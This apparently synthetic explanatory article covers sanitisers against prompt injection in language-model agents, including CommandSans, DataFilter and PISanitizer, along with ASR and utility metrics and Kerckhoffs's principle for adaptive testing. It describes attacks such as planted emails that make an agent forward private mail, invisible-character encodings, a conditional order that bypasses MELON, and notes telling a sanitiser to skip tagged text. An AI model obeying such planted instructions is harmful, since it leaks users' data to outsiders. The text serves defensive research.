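# Testing text-sanitising defences for language models against human attackers who adapt

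## What a text sanitiser does and how it is attacked

A text sanitiser, or text-preprocessing defence, is a program that changes untrusted text before it reaches a language model. It deletes, rewrites or re-encodes the text to remove or disable any instructions an outsider has planted. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, need this protection because they follow instructions written in ordinary language and cannot reliably identify who wrote them.

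Sanitising input is an older idea than language models. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) compares sanitising a language model's input to filtering a phone number field on a web form, which may accept only digits and hyphens to keep a visitor from entering a database command. An email can properly contain almost any sentence, including instructions, so a language model's input is much harder to sanitise.

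### The planted message

Suppose Anna asks her email assistant to summarise her unread messages. The assistant is an agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, search or a bank interface. The model writes a call to the mail-reading tool, and ordinary software runs the call and returns the text of the messages to the model. This text is called the tool output, and outsiders wrote part of it. In one message, a stranger mentions that lunch has moved to Friday and then tells the assistant to forward Anna's private mail to an outside address. If the model follows this instruction, it writes a call to the mail-sending tool, and the software runs that call too.

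*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a nearly identical threat to Google's Gemini models. The attacker only needs to send an email, and does not control the user's request or know in advance what private data the agent will find.

The attack can work because a model reads all its text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's standing instructions, Anna's request and the stranger's email all arrive in that sequence. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that nothing in the sequence enforces a boundary between them. A developer can label the parts, but the model may still act on an order from the wrong one.

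A prompt injection is text, planted in the data a model reads, that makes the model follow an outsider's instruction. Anna's case is an indirect injection, because the attacker reaches the model through something it retrieves. Later papers usually cite *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) for this kind of attack. In a direct injection, the person using the model supplies the malicious text. A jailbreak is a direct injection meant to get round the model's safety rules, for example to obtain advice on committing a crime.

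An indirect injection can use entirely innocent wording. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account, which is routine when the account holder makes it but an attack when it appears in someone else's document. A filter that looks for offensive or dangerous content would miss it.

### The main kinds of sanitiser

The simplest sanitisers remove characters that people cannot see. Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol a number, includes characters that control layout or joining and print nothing. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters and found 130 that left no visible trace in a terminal, a text document or a data file. An attacker can spell out an instruction in such characters. If the input is "Lunch is on Friday"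 with 96 invisible characters after the first word, the sanitiser removes them and passes on only the visible sentence.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models would obey instructions written in invisible characters. It used two encodings, one of which needs 96 invisible characters for a 12-character instruction. The models almost never obeyed these instructions unaided. When they could run code and had hints about the encoding, the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding led to obedience in 98 to 100% of cases. A sanitiser that removes every zero-width character would damage some Indian scripts and many compound emoji, which need those characters. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) covers related cleaning steps that remove text a web page hides off-screen and replace look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" inside an English word. None of these steps changes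 an instruction written in plain visible letters.

Paraphrasing and re-splitting target attacks that depend on exact wording. A paraphraser is a second model that restates the text, turning "Lunch has moved to Friday, see you at noon" into "We will now have lunch at noon on Friday", for example. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, adapted paraphrasing from defences for image classifiers. They tested it on jailbreaks in which a search program had added a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. A paraphraser tends to drop gibberish, but it is less likely to drop a plainly worded order, because an accurate paraphrase would preserve it.

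Re-splitting changes the tokens but not the letters, so a model that would normally read "studying" as one token receives "study" and "ing". Software builds long tokens by merging short ones, and Jain and colleagues skipped a random share of those merges. They reasoned that an optimised attack string may work only as one particular sequence of tokens. Re-splitting gives the model more tokens to read, and paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by roughly 10 to 15% in their tests.

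Other sanitisers try to remove only the injected instruction. If a text contains "Lunch has moved to Friday" followed by an instruction to the assistant, they pass on only the sentence about lunch. But legitimate emails often contain instructions too. A filter that deleted every imperative sentence would remove the contents of a test email headed "TODOs for the week", which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) mention in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. Their filter therefore takes the user's request as input along with the data, and is trained to keep imperatives relevant to the task.

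*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to mark, token by token, any instruction addressed to an AI system, and then removes it. It would remove an order to John's email assistant but keep a request that John pay a bill. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses written rules instead of a model. It replaces suspect passages, including claims that a payee's account has changed, with an inert placeholder.

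A sanitiser can also use a language model to rewrite the whole tool output. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) give the rewriting model both the user's task and the raw output, and the agent receives only the new version. The stranger's email might become "The sender has moved lunch to Friday", with the order removed. But the rewriter also reads the attacker's text and may follow the instructions in it. *No More, No Less* (2026) explains how a system called SIC checks for this. Before the rewrite, SIC adds a harmless instruction to the text, telling the reader to clean the windows. If that instruction is still there afterwards, the rewriter has failed and the agent stops. Das and colleagues addressed the same danger by choosing a small model that cannot follow instructions.

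Marking keeps the words but changes how they appear to the model. Hines and colleagues call their version spotlighting. Its lightest form puts symbols around the untrusted text and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. A stronger form puts a symbol between the words, which turns "Lunch has moved to Friday" into "Lunch^has^moved^to^Friday". The strongest form re-encodes the text in a way that capable models can read, such as base64, which turns "Lunch" into "THVuY2g=".

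Marking text works only if the model responds to the marks as intended. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that, for any marking that gives different texts different marked versions, some possible model reacts to the marked text exactly as another would to the raw text. The protection therefore depends on an assumption about the model, which no analysis of the surrounding program can check.

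A sanitiser can also convert text into an image. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) render each tool output as black type on a white background and leave the user's request as text. They argue that this helps because developers train models to obey written instructions, but mostly to describe images or answer questions about them. When they gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one as an image, the models followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often as the image.

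The effect varies by model and by what the attacker asks for. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also tested six models, and Qwen3-VL-8B still carried out 78% of planted commands to replace its answer. Using images instead of text also loses some precision, since one misread character can ruin an account number or a line of code.

### Sanitisers and detectors

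A detector also inspects text before the model acts on it, but it only decides whether the text contains an injection. If it does, the system blocks the input. In Anna's case, a sanitiser would remove the order and pass on the news about lunch, whereas a detector would withhold the message or halt the whole task. Some systems do both. SIC rewrites the text and also stops the agent when a check fails.

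Detectors and sanitisers make different mistakes. Das and colleagues stress that nearly all real traffic is harmless, so a detector's false alarms mostly affect honest users, who notice that their work is blocked. A sanitiser's mistakes are easier to miss. It may delete a line the user needed, or leave an attacker's instruction in text that is then treated as clean.

### Attack success rate and utility

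Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes with the defence in place. Researchers measure utility without an attack (benign utility) and with injections present (utility under attack). The invented figures below, for 100 attack cases and 100 ordinary tasks, show why a reader needs both ASR and utility.

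| Set-up | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40 | 80 |
| Filter that withholds every email | 0 | 5 |
| Filter that removes only invisible characters | 38 | 80 |
| Sanitiser that removes most planted orders | 4 | 76 |

Neither ASR nor utility is enough to judge a defence by itself, because a defence can get the best ASR by making the assistant useless, and a filter that stops almost nothing can get a perfect utility score. Real results can be as lopsided as those in the second row. Das and colleagues ran one detector with GPT-4o and measured an ASR of zero, but the agent completed only 7% of its ordinary tasks, against 69% with no defence.

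A low attack success rate can also result from a weak agent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often fail to complete the attacker's task even when the injection works.

The ASR also depends on the denominator. Suppose ten people each make 100 attempts against the sanitiser in the last row, spread over 50 test cases. Twenty attempts succeed, and between them they break ten different cases. The ASR is then 2% measured over attempts and 20% measured over test cases. The second figure is a union ASR, the share of test cases that at least one attack from a pool breaks. Both figures are correct, so an ASR is ambiguous unless the report states its denominator.

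### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack, also called a static attack, is written before the defence is tested and is not changed in response to it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or revises based on how the particular defence works or responds. The stranger's attack is fixed if he sends Anna's assistant the same message that worked on other assistants. It is adaptive if he learns that her sanitiser deletes sentences addressed to an AI system and rewrites his order as a company rule about handling mail. If the defence puts marks around the text, he might forge the closing mark. Hines and colleagues concede that an attacker who learns the developer's instructions could easily do this, and recommend against that form of marking. Security engineers usually assume that an attacker will learn such details, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

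Shi and colleagues tested the same defences in both ways. They first searched for attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0, then tried those attacks with each defence switched on. Next, they repeated the search with each defence running, so that the search could adapt to it. They treat the gap between the two success rates as a measure of how much the first kind of test overstates a defence's effectiveness.

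A red team is a group of people asked to attack a system to find its weaknesses. They tend to be adaptive, since they see what fails and try something else. In automated red teaming, a program proposes attacks, tries them and refines the ones that come closest to succeeding.

### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on sanitisers for agents comes from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a bank; a travel agency; and the workplace chat service Slack. Each setting has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker goals, and the test pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. In the bank, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants money sent to his own account. The first version had 97 tasks and 629 pairs, with 40 tasks and 6 goals for the workspace,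 21 and 5 for Slack, 20 and 7 for travel, and 16 and 9 for the bank. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used 949 pairs.

The attack text goes into places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

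AgentDojo was designed as a framework to which others would add new attacks, and the AgentDojo paper warns that testing against a fixed list is weak evidence of robustness. But its stock attack, a message telling the agent that it must do something else before the user's task, became a standard test. Das and colleagues report results on it, as do Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who also found faults in the scoring. In some cases the planted text overwrote information that the user's task required, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could have completed the task even if it resisted the attack. Other checks failed agents that had completed the task but sent an extra message. Fixing these faults raised the measured utility under attack of an undefended GPT-4o from 61% to 72%.

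## Why the attacker is assumed to know the defence

The assumption that an attacker has full knowledge of a defence comes from military cryptography. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for it in his 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*. His argument relies on a cipher having a key that its users can change, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would be in a sanitiser.

### Kerckhoffs's six requirements

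The French army of the day used a code dictionary, a book of secret equivalents for ordinary words and phrases. Anyone who got hold of the book could read the messages. Kerckhoffs recalls that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

A few people exchanging letters for a short time can choose among many ingenious ciphers, Kerckhoffs writes. A system that the commanders of an army will share indefinitely has to meet six requirements:

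1. It must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm.
3. Its users must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

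Cryptographers now call the second requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. Petitcolas's encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern version, which is that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of tables, code books and machines, not of the key. If many officers carry the same book, the enemy may capture a copy in any engagement, so his argument did not depend on treason. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

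Some authorities of the time disagreed. They said that battlefield orders matter for three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, and the army can always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay valuable for much longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve him. And once the enemy has broken one message, he can instantly read every other message in the same key. Kerckhoffs thought that a changeable key was essential, but he did not trust an army to keep changing it through a long campaign.

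### Shannon's restatement

Claude Shannon put the principle into mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key, and gave each key a probability. He assumed that the enemy "knows the system", meaning the whole family and all the probabilities, but does not know which key the sender chose.

Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know what system they face. He answered by treating this uncertainty as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher the sender used, the choice of type is the first part of the key. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Hiding which of three ciphers with that many keys each is in use only triples the number of possibilities.

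His other answer was that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. He compared it to game theory, which assumes that an opponent finds out a player's strategy.

Shannon also considered a cipher with only one key and concluded that it has no secrecy, because the enemy can apply the one possible inverse and read the message. A cipher protects a message only because the enemy doesn't know which of several possible keys the sender used.

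### Looking for a sanitiser's key

Most sanitisers do the same thing to every text, so in Shannon's terms they have a single key. This is less damaging than it would be for a cipher, which has to hide a message. A sanitiser has to stop an instruction from working, and it may be able to do so without any secret. A filter that lets only digits into a phone number field works just as well against someone who has read its code, although nobody has an equally simple rule for email.

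If a defence relies on a secret, the secret should work like a cryptographic key. It must have many possible values and be easy for the owner to replace, and an attacker who knows everything else must be unable to break the defence without it. Three things could serve as a sanitiser's secret: the weights of the models involved, random changes to the text, and a hidden test prompt.

Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Companies keep the weights of many commercial models secret, but in Kerckhoffs's terms they are closer to the code dictionary than to the key, because many customers share the same weights and replacing them means training the model again. Hiding the weights also protects a defence less than one might expect. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They generally recommend attack methods that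 work directly on the text, and found that attacks which use the weights to calculate which tokens to change are still unreliable.

Random changes work more like a secret key. The re-splitting method that Jain and colleagues tested makes a new random choice for each text, which an attacker cannot predict even with the source code. But this does nothing against a plainly worded order, which means the same thing however the software splits its words. A developer could also put a new random closing mark after every email. A stranger could not forge the mark, but the model might still obey an order he writes in the email itself.

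Random changes to the text are weaker protection than a secret key when the attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose an attack works on 5% of the random choices, and the attacker sends it fifty times. If the choices are independent, the chance that at least one message works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. By comparison, each guess at a modern 128-bit cipher key has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right.

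A hidden test prompt seems the most like a cryptographic key, because its owner can change the secret word in it at any time. Data Sentinel, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the untrusted text that follows. If the model repeats the word, the system treats the text as safe. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model that got past this check in every case, after which the main model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The attack they print does not mention the secret word. It presents the attacker's task as the main one and the user's task as a step towards it. Changing the word would not help against such an attack, because the attacker does not need to know it.

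### The average and the maximum

The difference between a fixed test and robustness can be written as two formulas. Let s(D, a) be the share of test cases in which attack a succeeds against defence D. A fixed test averages the results of n fixed attacks:

F(D) = [s(D, a₁) + s(D, a₂) + … + s(D, aₙ)] / n

Robustness concerns the best attack available once the defence is in place:

R(D) = the maximum of s(D, a) over every attack a in the set A

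The set A contains everything the attacker could do. For the stranger writing to Anna, that is every email he could send. In real use, the attacker acts after the defence is chosen, which is what the title *The Attacker Moves Second* refers to. The fixed test reverses this order, so the developer can choose a defence that suits the attacks.

An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, and the best of n attacks cannot beat the best attack in the whole of A. Therefore:

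F(D) ≤ the largest of s(D, a₁), …, s(D, aₙ) ≤ R(D)

Testing with adaptive attacks usually raises the middle term, but even a very good red team tries only some of the attacks in A. Any experiment therefore gives a lower bound on R(D). A low ASR may mean that the defence is strong or that the search for attacks was weak. Nasr and colleagues likewise conclude that testers should try as hard as they can to break a defence, and that failing to do so does not prove it robust. An upper bound needs an argument that covers every attack in A, like the argument for the digits-only filter.

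The bound holds only if the testers' attacks belong to A, so a result that depends on having the weights gives no bound for an attacker who cannot get them. A small test can also overstate an attack's true success rate by chance.

R(D) itself may understate the danger, because it covers only attackers who use the same text for every target. Suppose one attack breaks only the first of two test cases and another breaks only the second. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each case succeeds in both. The union ASR captures this effect for the attacks in a pool, but it is still a lower bound on what an attacker could do with all of A.

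### A filter that deletes phrases

Suppose a filter deletes twenty stock phrases from email before an agent reads it, such as those telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Suppose also that an attack using one of these phrases fails once the phrase is deleted, and that the agent obeys any order that reaches it intact. The test results then depend entirely on who writes the attacks.

| Attacks tried | ASR over attacks |
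|---|---|
| 100 attacks that use the listed phrases | 0% |
| 95 attacks that use the listed phrases and 5 that do not | 5% |
| The same 100 attacks, after the developer adds the five new wordings to the list | 0% |
| Attacks by someone who has read the current list | 100% |

F(D) is zero in the first row, while R(D) is 100% in every row. Adding the five new wordings improves the test score but doesn't change the maximum, because there are always more ways to word an order. Knowing how the filter works may even give the attacker new options. If the filter goes through the text only once, he can put one listed phrase inside another, so that deleting the inner phrase leaves the outer one intact.

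Now suppose the developer keeps the list secret. The attacker has to try different wordings until one works. If the list covers 80% of the wordings that occur to him, he will have to send five emails on average, four more than if he knew the list.

### What secrecy bought MELON

Nasr and colleagues measured the effect of secrecy on a real defence, the detector described in *MELON* (2025). It runs an agent twice and compares the tool calls. In Anna's case, the first run contains her request and her emails. The second run keeps the emails but replaces her request with a neutral prompt that normally needs no tools. If the agent tries to forward her mail in both runs, the instruction probably came from the emails, because the neutral prompt does not require it. The detector therefore records the tool calls from the second run and raises an alarm when a call in the first run is similar enough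 to one of them.

The comparison fails if the planted order takes effect only in the real run. An attacker who knows about the second run can try to make this happen by writing a conditional order that a model will ignore if it is only summarising the text.

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with an automated search that repeatedly revised its attack texts. The agent ran on Llama-3.3-70B. With no explicit knowledge of the defence, the search succeeded in 76% of test cases because it happened to find texts that triggered the malicious tool call only in the real run. When the researchers simulated an attacker who knew the MELON paper and its implementation perfectly, the search quickly found this conditional approach and succeeded in 95% of cases.

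MELON held in 24% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about it, and in 5% when the attacker knew everything. Secrecy helped, but the defence failed in most cases even without a leak. The fully informed attacker knew everything in the paper and the code, so the 19-point gap overstates what hiding the prompt alone would achieve. The MELON paper also prints the prompt in an appendix, where anyone could have read it.

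### When secrecy helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why computer security experts distrust secrecy while soldiers rely on it. He asks how much disclosing a defence would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. An army gains little from disclosure because it knows who its defenders are and can order them to make changes. Disclosure is more useful for widely used software because many people who don't know one another need to hear about a flaw.

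An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser but badly against the next, who has seen or heard where it is. Secrecy loses value when attackers can attack repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. The defender can recover some of that value by moving the pits at random between attacks, much as a sanitiser might change its random choices. Swire also notes that a hidden camera stays useful for longer than a pit, because an intruder can walk past it without noticing it. By the same reasoning, a company may gain more from hiding how it monitors its agents than from hiding a filter whose effects attackers can observe.

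Judging by Swire's conditions, secrecy will probably give a popular email assistant little protection. Sending another message takes almost no effort. The stranger may not see how Anna's assistant responds, but he can open his own account with the same assistant and practise by sending messages to himself. Swire similarly notes that a hacker can buy many copies of packaged software and does not mind ruining a few. Secrecy should last longer for a sanitiser that one bank has built for internal use and that outsiders cannot easily test.

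Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, challenges Kerckhoffs's principle more directly. He compares security to poker, in which players hide their cards, try to conceal their habits and try to work out those of their opponents. The cards correspond to a key and the habits to a system's design. Pavlovic argues that a defender can improve the odds by studying attackers and obscuring the design, as well as by protecting the key.

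Pavlovic's everyday example is the child-proof lock, which usually has no key and works because a toddler does not understand the mechanism. DVDs relied on similar protection. Each disc had to carry the key needed to play it, so the makers could only hide the key in an obscure place. This stopped most buyers from copying discs until programmers worked out the system to play DVDs on Linux computers. He accepts that such obscurity stops working over time, and that the defender then has to restore it with new features or lawsuits.

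Pavlovic also accepts that attackers can usually reconstruct hidden code. He more ambitiously proposes a system with open code that is very hard to devise attacks against, even if those attacks would be easy to carry out. This would be compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. Finding a wording that gets through such a sanitiser would take enormous effort, but the MELON result is discouraging about the prospect of building one.

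Secrecy may also drive away people who would have helped. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models hackers who each choose a system to examine. Well-meaning hackers report the flaws they find, while malicious ones exploit them and usually have more to gain. Closed systems take more effort to examine, so they attract mainly hackers who expect a large reward, who are disproportionately malicious. The paper proves that, with enough hackers, the first to find a flaw is more likely to be malicious if the system is closed than if it is open.

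Their proof requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost. It also covers only finding flaws, not repairing them, which limits how far it applies to sanitisers. A programmer can often fix an ordinary software bug for good once someone reports it, but when someone reports a flaw in a phrase filter, its owner can block one wording and the attacker can use another. Openness would help more if the reports persuaded the owner to change the design.

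A company can keep its sanitiser's design private and still test it against people who have read it. Any benefit from secrecy then adds to the protection the company has measured. If it wants to count the delay that secrecy causes attackers as part of its protection, it should measure that delay rather than guess it. It could give the documentation to one group of attackers and withhold it from another, then compare how many attempts or hours each group needs. In a comment on *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack, 2004), a blog post about his article, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack.

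Kerckhoffs's reply about the three-hour cipher, that breaking one message exposed all the others in the same key, also applies to sanitisers. A wording that gets past a sanitiser may work on every mailbox that the same version protects. If secrecy delays an attacker by ten hours and the wording then works on 10,000 mailboxes, the delay is 3.6 seconds per mailbox.

### Levels of knowledge

"Knowing the defence" can mean several things, so a test result is hard to interpret unless the testers state what the attackers knew.

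| What the attacker has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A general description of the method | Choosing a kind of attack that the method does not address |
| Source code and prompts | Reading the exact rules, and running a private copy if the models are available |
| Model weights | Calculating how a change to the text affects the model, with unlimited private trials |
| Live feedback | Seeing which texts get through, and revising them accordingly |

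An attacker may have any combination of these. Someone may have read the source code but have no access to the running system, or may learn a great deal by querying the system without ever seeing the code. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model: white-box access to the weights and internal calculations, black-box access to the scores the model gives to possible outputs, and black-box access to only its final text. Knowledge of the defence is separate from access to the model. In the MELON experiment, the researchers varied the information about the defence given to the search and kept the model the same.

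Feedback also varies in detail. If the detector's score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the attacker learns that a change helped, even though the detector still blocked the text. If he sees just a refusal, he learns only that this version failed. The stranger attacking Anna gets even less feedback, since he may learn nothing unless her private mail arrives in his inbox. He would learn much more by trying attacks on his own account with the same assistant, so a test that limits attackers to the feedback they would get from Anna's account will underestimate him.

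Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red teamers the details of every defence in the system. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the red teamers would also get the weights, and the company would withhold only values that the system can easily replace, such as a random mark generated for each email. Outside testers can rarely obtain a commercial model's weights. Without them, their results are a lower bound on what the company's staff, or a thief with a copy of the weights, could achieve.

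## Tests against fixed lists of attacks

Most published scores for sanitisers come from running fixed lists of attacks through AgentDojo or a similar benchmark. Such a score is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, but many sanitisers score so well that readers may take the results as proof of safety. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how each sanitiser learned to recognise attacks and how closely the test attacks resemble its training examples.

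### CommandSans

Das and colleagues published CommandSans in October 2025. They designed it on the principle that data should contain no commands for the program reading it, so the sanitiser does not need to identify the sender's intent. If someone writes to Anna's assistant and asks for a polite reply, CommandSans should delete that request too.

The researchers first had GPT-4 label 4,000 texts, half from a set of tool-calling tasks and half from a set of general requests to language models. They told it to put tags around any instruction meant for an AI and to leave instructions to people untagged. They checked samples of 100 texts by hand and found errors in fewer than 5% on average. The texts included no attacks. Realistic attacks are hard to collect in large numbers, whereas ordinary instructions to AI systems are plentiful.

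Next, the researchers trained a much smaller model on the labelled texts. This model has a few hundred million weights and does not generate text. It processes up to 512 tokens at a time and classifies each one as part of an instruction to an AI or not. Most tokens are not, so the researchers penalised mistakes on instruction tokens more heavily during training. Ordinary software then deletes the tagged tokens and gives the agent the rest. If the classifier tags a harmless word by mistake, the agent loses that word but can carry on with the task.

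Das and colleagues show that using GPT-4 itself as the sanitiser is dangerous, even though it produced the labels. They wrote an email with a note telling any program that was looking for instructions to skip everything between a certain pair of tags, and they put the real order to the agent between those tags. GPT-4 followed the note and returned the email with nothing labelled. The small classifier can't follow such a note, because it can only give each token one of two labels. It can still give the wrong label, as human attackers later showed.

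The table gives the results on AgentDojo for an agent running on GPT-4o. The attack was AgentDojo's stock message.

| Defence | ASR over test cases | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.67% | 69.07% |
| Detector that blocks the agent | 0.00% | 7.22% |
| Sanitiser trained to recognise attacks | 21.92% | 79.38% |
| CommandSans | 5.80% | 74.23% |
| CommandSans, hardened version | 3.48% | 77.32% |

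The sanitiser in the third row has a similar design to CommandSans, but the researchers trained it on examples of attacks instead of instructions in general. It let through almost four times as many attacks as CommandSans, which suggests that looking for any instruction to an AI works better than looking only for malicious ones. Its training labels were also cruder, marking each passage as a whole as malicious or harmless, which may explain part of the gap.

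CommandSans's effect on the ASR varied widely across AgentDojo's four settings. The ASR fell from 92.38% to 12.38% in Slack and from 62.50% to 0.69% in the bank, but rose from 11.43% to 22.14% in the travel agency. Das and colleagues do not explain the rise. The classifier may have deleted the most suspicious part of the message but left enough of the instruction for the agent to follow.

The effect on utility also varied by model. With CommandSans, GPT-4o completed five more of the 97 ordinary tasks than without it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed eleven fewer, 66 instead of 77. Das and colleagues describe the loss of utility as insignificant. A difference of a few tasks could easily be chance, but a drop of eleven is large enough that the test should be repeated.

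The researchers also used BIPIA, a benchmark of varied instructions hidden in emails, tables, news articles and questions about code. The instructions do not rely on stock phrases. The target model was again GPT-4o.

| BIPIA task | ASR, no defence | ASR, CommandSans | ASR, hardened version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about emails | 68.5% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Questions about tables | 63.0% | 11.0% | 45.0% |
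| News summaries | 61.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| Questions about code | 35.5% | 35.0% | 33.0% |
| Overall | 57.1% | 13.8% | 26.5% |

CommandSans barely helped with code. The researchers examined the failures and found that it had neutralised the instructions correctly but left the malicious code beside them. A line of code is not an instruction to an AI system, so the classifier did not tag it.

Das and colleagues made the hardened version in response to the human attackers. They added about 5,400 synthetic tool outputs containing text from a collection of direct injections, and scattered random characters and web-page tags through the training texts. This helped on AgentDojo and even more on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 cases in which a simulated tool output contains an injected order. With GPT-4 as the agent, the ASR on InjecAgent was 46.4% without a defence, 29.1% with the original CommandSans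 and 4.6% with the hardened version. On BIPIA, however, the hardened version let through almost twice as many attacks as the original, a weakness that tests on AgentDojo and InjecAgent alone would not have revealed.

### DataFilter

DataFilter, from Wang and colleagues, writes out a cleaned copy of the text instead of tagging tokens. It is a retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and it reads the user's request together with the untrusted data. The researchers made its training examples from Alpaca, a public collection of requests, using the 19,000 that come with a piece of data to work on. They took a request u with its data x, picked another request u′ with its data x′, and inserted the second pair into the first:

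input: u, and x with u′ + x′ inserted → correct output: x

The filter learned to remove instructions that do not belong to the user's task. The researchers put the injection at the start of the data in 20% of cases, at the end in another 20%, and at a random point in the rest. They also included clean examples, from which the filter learned to copy harmless text unchanged. Early versions tended to delete an injection and then invent an ending for the document. To fix this, the researchers cut some training texts short so the filter would learn to stop where its data stopped.

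Wang and colleagues also trained a filter that did not see the user's request. None of the AgentDojo attacks they tried succeeded against it, because it deleted everything that looked like an instruction, including many sentences that users needed.

The full DataFilter did almost as well without that drawback. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo with four different wrappers, the text placed around an attacker's order to make the agent obey it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the two strongest wrappers succeeded in over 42% of cases without a defence and in at most 0.2% with DataFilter. The agent completed 79.4% of its ordinary tasks with DataFilter, compared with 81.4% without a defence. On InjecAgent, the attack success rate for plain orders fell from 34.4% to 2.0%. A third benchmark, SEP, hides a question with a known answer in ordinary text and checks whether the answer appears in the model's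 output. DataFilter reduced the success rate of the most effective attack on an undefended Llama 3.1 8B from 95.0% to 4.6%.

DataFilter is a language model that can follow instructions, so it might have the same weakness as GPT-4 in the labelling experiment. Wang and colleagues tested this with attacks addressed to the filter itself. Some told it to do nothing, and others greeted it by name and presented the attacker's order as the clean data it should output. The filter reduced the success rate of these attacks from 15.7% to 0% on AgentDojo and from 72.2% to 1.0% on SEP with GPT-4o. Training a model for one narrow task can evidently make it much more resistant to instructions to do something else.

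The researchers wrote these attacks with DataFilter in mind, which made them adaptive, but nobody revised them after they failed. Wang and colleagues also report a harder test, using the automated search that Nasr and colleagues had used against other defences. A language model was given information about the system and its defence, and repeatedly rewrote the attacks. The ASR on AgentDojo was 100% with no defence and 83% with DataFilter. Some of the successful texts presented the attacker's order as a necessary step in the user's own task, which blurs the distinction between relevant and irrelevant instructions that DataFilter relies on.

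### Sanitisers based on attention and contradiction

A model's tendency to follow instructions can also help to locate an attack. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tell a model to follow any instructions in the untrusted text and have it generate one token of its answer. They then read the model's attention weights, which indicate how much it drew on each input token to generate that answer. If Anna's email contains an instruction, the words of that instruction should have high weights. The software smooths the weights along the text, finds the strongest cluster of high values and deletes the corresponding words if the cluster passes a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case there are several injections. Following the injected instruction does no harm at this stage because the model's one-token answer never reaches the agent.

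Geng and colleagues argue that this puts the attacker in a dilemma, since a more compelling instruction draws more attention and is easier to find. They tested PISanitizer on six kinds of long document, mostly between 4,000 and 20,000 tokens. It cut the attacks' success rate from as high as 100% to at most 4%.

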